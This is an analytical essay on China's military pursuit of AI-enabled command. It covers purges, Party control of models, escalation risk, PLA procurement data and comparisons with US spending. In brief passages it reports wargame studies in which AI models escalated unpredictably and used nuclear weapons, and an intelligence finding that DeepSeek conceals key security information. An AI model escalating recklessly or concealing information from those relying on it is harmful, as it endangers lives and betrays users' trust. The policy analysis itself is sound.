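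Events since her chapter appeared make the motive easier to believe. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* notes that only one general now serves with Xi on the Central Military Commission. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 officers who are missing or may have been purged.

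In *China's AI Arsenal*, the three CSET researchers write that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command". They think the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as an alternative to weak, inexperienced officers. They examined thousands of PLA procurement requests, which are good evidence that it wants such systems but weak evidence of why. Their argument is mostly about competence, while Nouwens's is about loyalty. Software that proposes options may help an inexperienced officer, but a disloyal one can ignore it, so only a system that acted without the officer would solve the problem Nouwens describes.

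Xi also has a simpler option, which is to replace the officers. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow examines their careers and concludes that most purges aim to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA and prepare it for combat, rather than to settle factional disputes. Char (2026), in *A New Milestone in China's Military Transformation*, argues that Xi now has more freedom to reshape the force. If they are right, leaders may have less need to use AI to work around their generals, though losing so many experienced commanders could make its advice more attractive.

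The Party would also have to control the military's AI. Nouwens points out that automated decisions must follow the Party's priorities, and PLA authors fear that foreign training data carry "preset political stances". Chinese models may ease that fear. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with an OpenAI model on 1,200 questions, each asked in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. R1's answers showed substantially more Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment than the OpenAI model's.

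But a politically obedient model can give bad advice. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek "conceals key information" when discussing Estonian security. A commander who relied on such a model could miss what it conceals. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may assume its systems will be.

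An automated command system would still depend on people to supply its data, set its objectives and buy its equipment. Frohman and Rausch describe corruption in the PLA's weapons procurement, and that corruption could leave the Party with a command system that is politically reliable but doesn't work.

### Misreading an automated decision

Nouwens also warns that AI command would probably increase the risk of escalation, because foreign governments lack an understanding of how the PLA reaches decisions and what data its automated decisions use. If Chinese aircraft suddenly turned towards a Taiwanese base, a foreign government would have to guess whether Xi had ordered it, a local commander had improvised, or software had misread a radar track. If it guessed wrong, it could retaliate for an attack that nobody intended.

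The argument assumes that outsiders understand the PLA's human decisions better than they would understand automated ones. That is doubtful, since they cannot agree on why its top generals lost their posts. The argument also assumes that an uncertain government will act rather than wait, and that AI will influence decisions that could start a war.

CSET researchers found in *China's AI Arsenal* that some of the decision-support systems the PLA has requested would use publicly available data. An enemy that flooded social media with false signals to confuse these systems could also provoke a reaction it did not want.

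Chinese authors seem to disagree about how serious the risk is, but the two reviews chose their articles differently. Bresnick searched for AI alongside terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which favours writers who already think about escalation. Many of the journals Wang and colleagues used are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may discuss the subject in classified journals or leave it to civilian experts.

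The best reply to Nouwens comes from experiments, though their results are mixed. Jensen and colleagues note that AI models escalated unpredictably in some simulations and even used nuclear weapons, but that another study found AI did not necessarily lead to escalation in a wargame. PLA authors also want humans to keep making strategic decisions. Both points weaken the claim that AI itself pushes countries towards war. They do less to address the risk of misunderstanding, because an opponent can misread even a cautious system, and a tactical decision can start a crisis before any leader is involved.

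In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Jensen and Atalan propose giving leaders a way to ask whether an apparent signal reflects official policy, machine error or manipulation by someone else. This would address the misunderstanding directly, but only if the side whose system made the mistake already knew about it.

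## How far adoption has gone and how China compares with the United States

How much these risks matter today depends on how much AI the PLA has put into use, and nobody outside China can measure that reliably. Analysts can count new ships and aircraft, but Nouwens points out that AI entering a force is much harder to see. Existing studies list the uses the PLA is exploring and describe individual projects, but they cannot show how far AI has spread through each service. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, chiefly what the PLA buys.

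### What the PLA bought in 2020

AI accounted for 1.9% of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020, according to the figures Nouwens uses. But her table of the five services shows a share at least twice as high for each one. An average cannot be lower than every figure in it, so the two sets of figures must cover different buyers.

Nouwens credits the data to *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases*, which CSET published in August 2023. The numbers match those in CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning*, which explains the difference. Fedasiuk and colleagues began with 18,354 public notices of equipment contracts, of which the five services awarded only 3,726. State-owned defence companies, military research institutes, academies and theatre commands awarded the rest, and AI made up very little of what they bought.

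| Buyer | AI share of contracts | AI-related contracts | All public equipment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Force | 8.5% | 58 | 682 |
| Rocket Force | 5.8% | 4 | 69 |
| Air Force | 5.0% | 10 | 199 |
| Navy | 4.6% | 51 | 1,102 |
| Strategic Support Force | 3.9% | 65 | 1,674 |
| Five services together | 5.0% | 188 | 3,726 |
| All other buyers | 1.1% | 155 | 14,628 |
| Total | 1.9% | 343 | 18,354 |

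The 5% figure better describes the armed services themselves. The 1.9% figure covers a wider system that includes the companies building the PLA's weapons, whose purchases in this period ranged from ball bearings and toilet seats to finished combat drones.

The ranking of the services by AI's share of their contracts is less meaningful than it seems. The Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare until the PLA dissolved it in 2024, awarded the most AI contracts but ranked last because it bought so much else. The Rocket Force ranked second with only four AI contracts, and would have fallen below the Navy with three.

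All these percentages are based on the number of contracts, not their value, so an intelligent alarm system costing about $1,300 counts as much as a $3 million platform for managing drone data. The researchers searched contract titles for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 matches and removed 180 that had no clear link to AI. They kept off-the-shelf drones, some of which may contain little AI. They also think the PLA's largest AI programmes are probably secret and therefore missing from the count.

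Nouwens uses the same data to show what each service wanted AI for. All five bought it for autonomous vehicles, but only two for command, control and communications. These categories are less certain than the totals. When Fedasiuk and colleagues checked their labels with an AI research assistant, it agreed with them in half the cases, and in 62% after one of the researchers revised some labels.

### The American side of the ledger

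Fedasiuk and colleagues also used the contracts to estimate the PLA's annual spending on AI. They applied AI's 1.9% share of contracts to the roughly $86 billion that the PLA spends on equipment each year, which gave about $1.6 billion. They call this a floor, because secret programmes and research would add to it. But the calculation assumes that AI's share of spending equals its share of contracts. The public AI contracts that listed a price averaged only $240,000, so the true share of spending could be lower.

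The study's upper limit for Chinese spending was $2.7 billion, an earlier CSET estimate for defence-related AI research in 2018. The United States spent between $800 million and $1.3 billion on military AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems. The study concluded that the two militaries probably spent about the same on AI. But it counted drones as AI on the Chinese side, so a fairer comparison adds the two American categories together, for a total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On that basis the United States probably spent more, although the ranges overlap slightly.

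In a 2023 study, CSET compared 300 American and 119 Chinese military AI contracts from the same eight months of 2020. It found that the two militaries gave similar attention to similar uses, especially autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence and surveillance. Neither appeared to have invested much in AI for command and control, though CSET warns that this may be a result of its data and method.

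The larger American total does not show that the United States was buying more AI. Two years earlier, CSET had found 343 AI contracts in Chinese records from the same months, so the count depends heavily on which records researchers include. The two countries also have very different purchasing systems, and the pandemic was disrupting both. Universities won 14% of the Chinese contracts and 3% of the American ones, a difference that may be better evidence of how each country develops technology.

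### Hospitals and video games as stand-ins

Military AI is hard to observe, so Nouwens suggests watching civilian products that do similar work. Software that helps Chinese doctors make decisions could serve as a proxy for AI command, and AI in Chinese video games as a proxy for military simulation.

The medical comparison is reasonable up to a point. A diagnostic program, like a decision-support system for an officer, combines incomplete information and makes a recommendation that an expert can reject. If Chinese hospitals use such programs every day, China has engineers who can build them and professionals who are willing to work with them. But hospitals see many patients with the same disease and often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, while the PLA has no comparable number of battles to learn from. An enemy will also try to deceive a command system, a difficulty that diseases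 don't present.

Games are a better guide to some of the skills simulation needs, such as building a convincing virtual world and an opponent that adapts. They reveal little about accuracy, because a game studio succeeds if players enjoy the fight, even if no real army would behave that way.

Failure in these industries would be more informative than success. If hospitals with plentiful records could not make decision software work, it would be hard to believe that the PLA had done so with far less data. Success would remove that doubt, but it would not show that any company had adapted its product for the PLA or that officers trusted it.

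### Nine thousand requests

Nouwens ends her chapter by calling for research that compares Chinese writing on AI command with newer procurement records. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026) now covers many of those records. The three CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then focused on command, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

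Some of the requests resemble parts of the command system that PLA authors describe. In one, the PLA asked for software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, based on the time, place and circumstances of earlier ones. In another, it wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also requested programs that would combine data from different sensors to track ships, recognize submarines by sound or assess strike damage. The researchers also found a "collaborative tactical cloud" meant to link reconnaissance with supporting fire.

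Nouwens wrote that existing research had found few purchases of AI for command, but these documents show that the PLA was openly looking for such products while she was reviewing that research. The requests do not overturn her judgement that the command system is still "nascent", because a military issues a tender long before it fields a system.

A request shows that someone in the PLA wants a product. A company still has to win the contract and deliver something that works, and then the PLA has to test it, connect it to other equipment and train people to use it. If a naval unit requested ship-tracking software within four months, received a prototype that worked in clear weather but failed in fog, and bought nothing more, its request would still count among the 9,000.

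Probasco and colleagues say that the procurement requests do not show whether the PLA adopted a workable product, and that they have no information on how the systems performed. Most of the requests had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers identified none for a major weapons system. They take this as a sign of prototypes and experiments. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* goes a little further, reporting that the PLA is testing AI for uses from cyber defence to ship tracking. It probably is, though the requests do not record any tests.

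The jump from 343 contracts to 9,000 requests does not measure growth, because the older figure counts contracts awarded over eight months and the newer one counts requests made over two years. Probasco and colleagues also used a language model to help find relevant documents, and their definition includes data labelling and hardware that might support AI.

Contract awards are better evidence because they at least identify a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) found that 11 of the top 15 contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. CETC, the electronics group behind the Atlas drone swarm, was among the leading state companies. In the 2020 data, most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. Both findings can be true if many small firms win one or two contracts each while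 a few state groups win repeatedly.

A small company can supply a translation program or an image classifier, but the command brain, which would join the sensors and weapons of several services, would more likely come from a large defence group under a secret contract. Public tenders may therefore contain the least information about the system that most interests Nouwens.

### Three reports and three different questions

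Nouwens has published judgements on China's technology since 2018, and at first they seem to become more sceptical. In *Emerging technology dominance*, Nouwens and Legarda (2018) warned European governments that China wanted to "leapfrog" the United States and Europe in technologies with both civilian and military uses. They wrote that China aimed to overtake the West in AI by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, and considered it well placed to do so. Chinese companies had received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, and China's 1.4 billion mobile phone users gave its developers an enormous supply of data.

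Most of the military uses in that report were still plans. Nouwens and Legarda expected AI to be used in combat drones, missiles, cyberattacks and early-warning systems, but noted that armed forces had not fully integrated many of the new technologies yet.

Five years later, Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023), in *Software-defined Defence*, examined how China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were building software and AI into their armed forces. They judged that the West was ahead of China "for the moment" but its margin was shrinking rapidly, and they expected Chinese investment to narrow the West's military advantage further. The 2025 chapter found that AI command was at an early stage and listed many obstacles.

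Nouwens's view changed less than the questions she studied. The 2018 report was about national ambition and industry, and the 2023 report was about military software in general. In 2025 she concentrated on command, a very demanding use of AI, and assessed its maturity without comparing it with an American equivalent. China could be catching up in military software and still be years away from a working command brain. She still expects China to seek a first-mover advantage in AI command.

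Her evidence also changed. The optimism of 2018 came largely from government plans and investment figures, which show a state's aims. By 2025 she was reading PLA authors who had begun to think through how the technology would work and had found problems. The earlier reports also had co-authors, so some statements in them may not be her own view.

One of the targets was for China to overtake the West in AI by 2025. It had not done so in developing the most advanced models, where Probasco and colleagues still placed it behind the United States in February 2026. However, they describe China as a leader in facial recognition and competitive in language models.

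China's difficulties do not prove that it is behind the United States. PLA authors complain about incompatible standards and patchy networks, but the 2023 report by Soare and colleagues describes much the same trouble at the Pentagon. The American military had more than 685 AI projects and planned to spend $14 billion on AI between fiscal years 2016 and 2025. Yet its F-22 and F-35 fighters could not exchange data because their links were incompatible. The army, navy and air force were each developing a separate approach to joint command. Data-sharing problems had added $600 million to the cost of the air force's programme by the end of 2022, before it had delivered anything to users.

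### Money, research and American dates

In the 2025 chapter, Nouwens cites OECD estimates, published in 2024, that put American investment in AI-related sectors at $300 billion, Chinese investment at $91 billion and EU investment at $45 billion. She does not say which years the totals cover. China's total is less than a third of the American one. The 2017 figures for start-up funding give a very different impression, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

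China's position is stronger in research. According to the OECD data in the chapter, China's share of high-impact AI publications passed the American and European Union shares in 2019, and the American share has fallen since 2022. Good research gives the PLA more ideas and potential recruits, but it does not show that the PLA has turned any of that research into equipment.

Military budgets are more relevant, but only the American ones are reasonably open. The 2025 US defence budget set aside $1.8 billion for programmes directly focused on AI and another $1.5 billion for joint command and control, according to a paper from Wharton's Mack Institute. The Pentagon then awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as PYMNTS's *US Military Expands AI Investment With $800 Million in Contracts* reports. The aims included AI agents for battlefield planning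 and decision-making. China publishes no equivalent figures, and the estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion is too old to compare with these.

PLA authors follow American plans closely. In a July 2022 article in PLA Daily, Liu Dan of the North University of China wrote that the United States would establish an intelligent combat system by 2035 and integrate it fully into command by 2050. Liu predicted that American systems would by then be advanced enough to remove humans from the loop. The PLA has not published its own timetable for AI command, but Nouwens thinks that such dates probably influence it.

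The dates are close to China's 2035 and 2049 milestones, but this only weakly supports her inference. Those milestones are for the whole military and predate Liu's article, and 2049 is the centenary of the People's Republic. Liu's article is also a Chinese academic's account of American intentions. It shows what PLA readers were told to expect, and an officer who believed it might feel less urgency than one who looked at what the Americans already had. The Pentagon began using AI to analyse intelligence through Project Maven in 2017. Maven is a decision aid, far from the fully automated system Liu described, but it gave American forces an early start with such tools.

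### Who leads in 2026

The CSET researchers who studied the PLA's requests think the United States has the stronger position but could waste it. In *China's AI Arsenal*, they argue that the American military has advantages in computing power, talent and operational experience, but now has to deploy its AI systems more widely. In the *Wish List* study, Probasco and colleagues write that better American models do not guarantee that the US military will outdo the PLA in putting AI to use.

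Others differ on how secure the lead is. The 2023 IISS report stressed how quickly it was shrinking. Frohman and Rausch emphasise the PLA's own doubts more. They cite the statement in China's 2019 defence white paper that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries", and conclude that Chinese leaders still do not consider it world-class. But they rate some of its capabilities, including cyber and information warfare, as already world-class.

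The evidence for an American lead is strongest in models, computing power and experience. A lead in AI for command is harder to establish because China is much more secretive than the United States. Probasco and colleagues name decision-support systems such as the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta, but for China they cite only requests for such systems. This difference suggests that the United States is ahead, though part of it may reflect what China conceals.

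American announcements need as much scrutiny as Chinese tenders. A contract worth "up to" $200 million may end up costing less, and a count of 685 projects does not show how many work. Speed is a particular concern. Soare and colleagues found that only a quarter of American military development projects released new software at least every three months, while another quarter took 13 months or longer. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA's short deadlines could help it discover sooner what works, and they urge the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing. They also found that the PLA is at a disadvantage because many of its requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, while the Pentagon has a Defense Innovation Unit that helps it work with start-ups.
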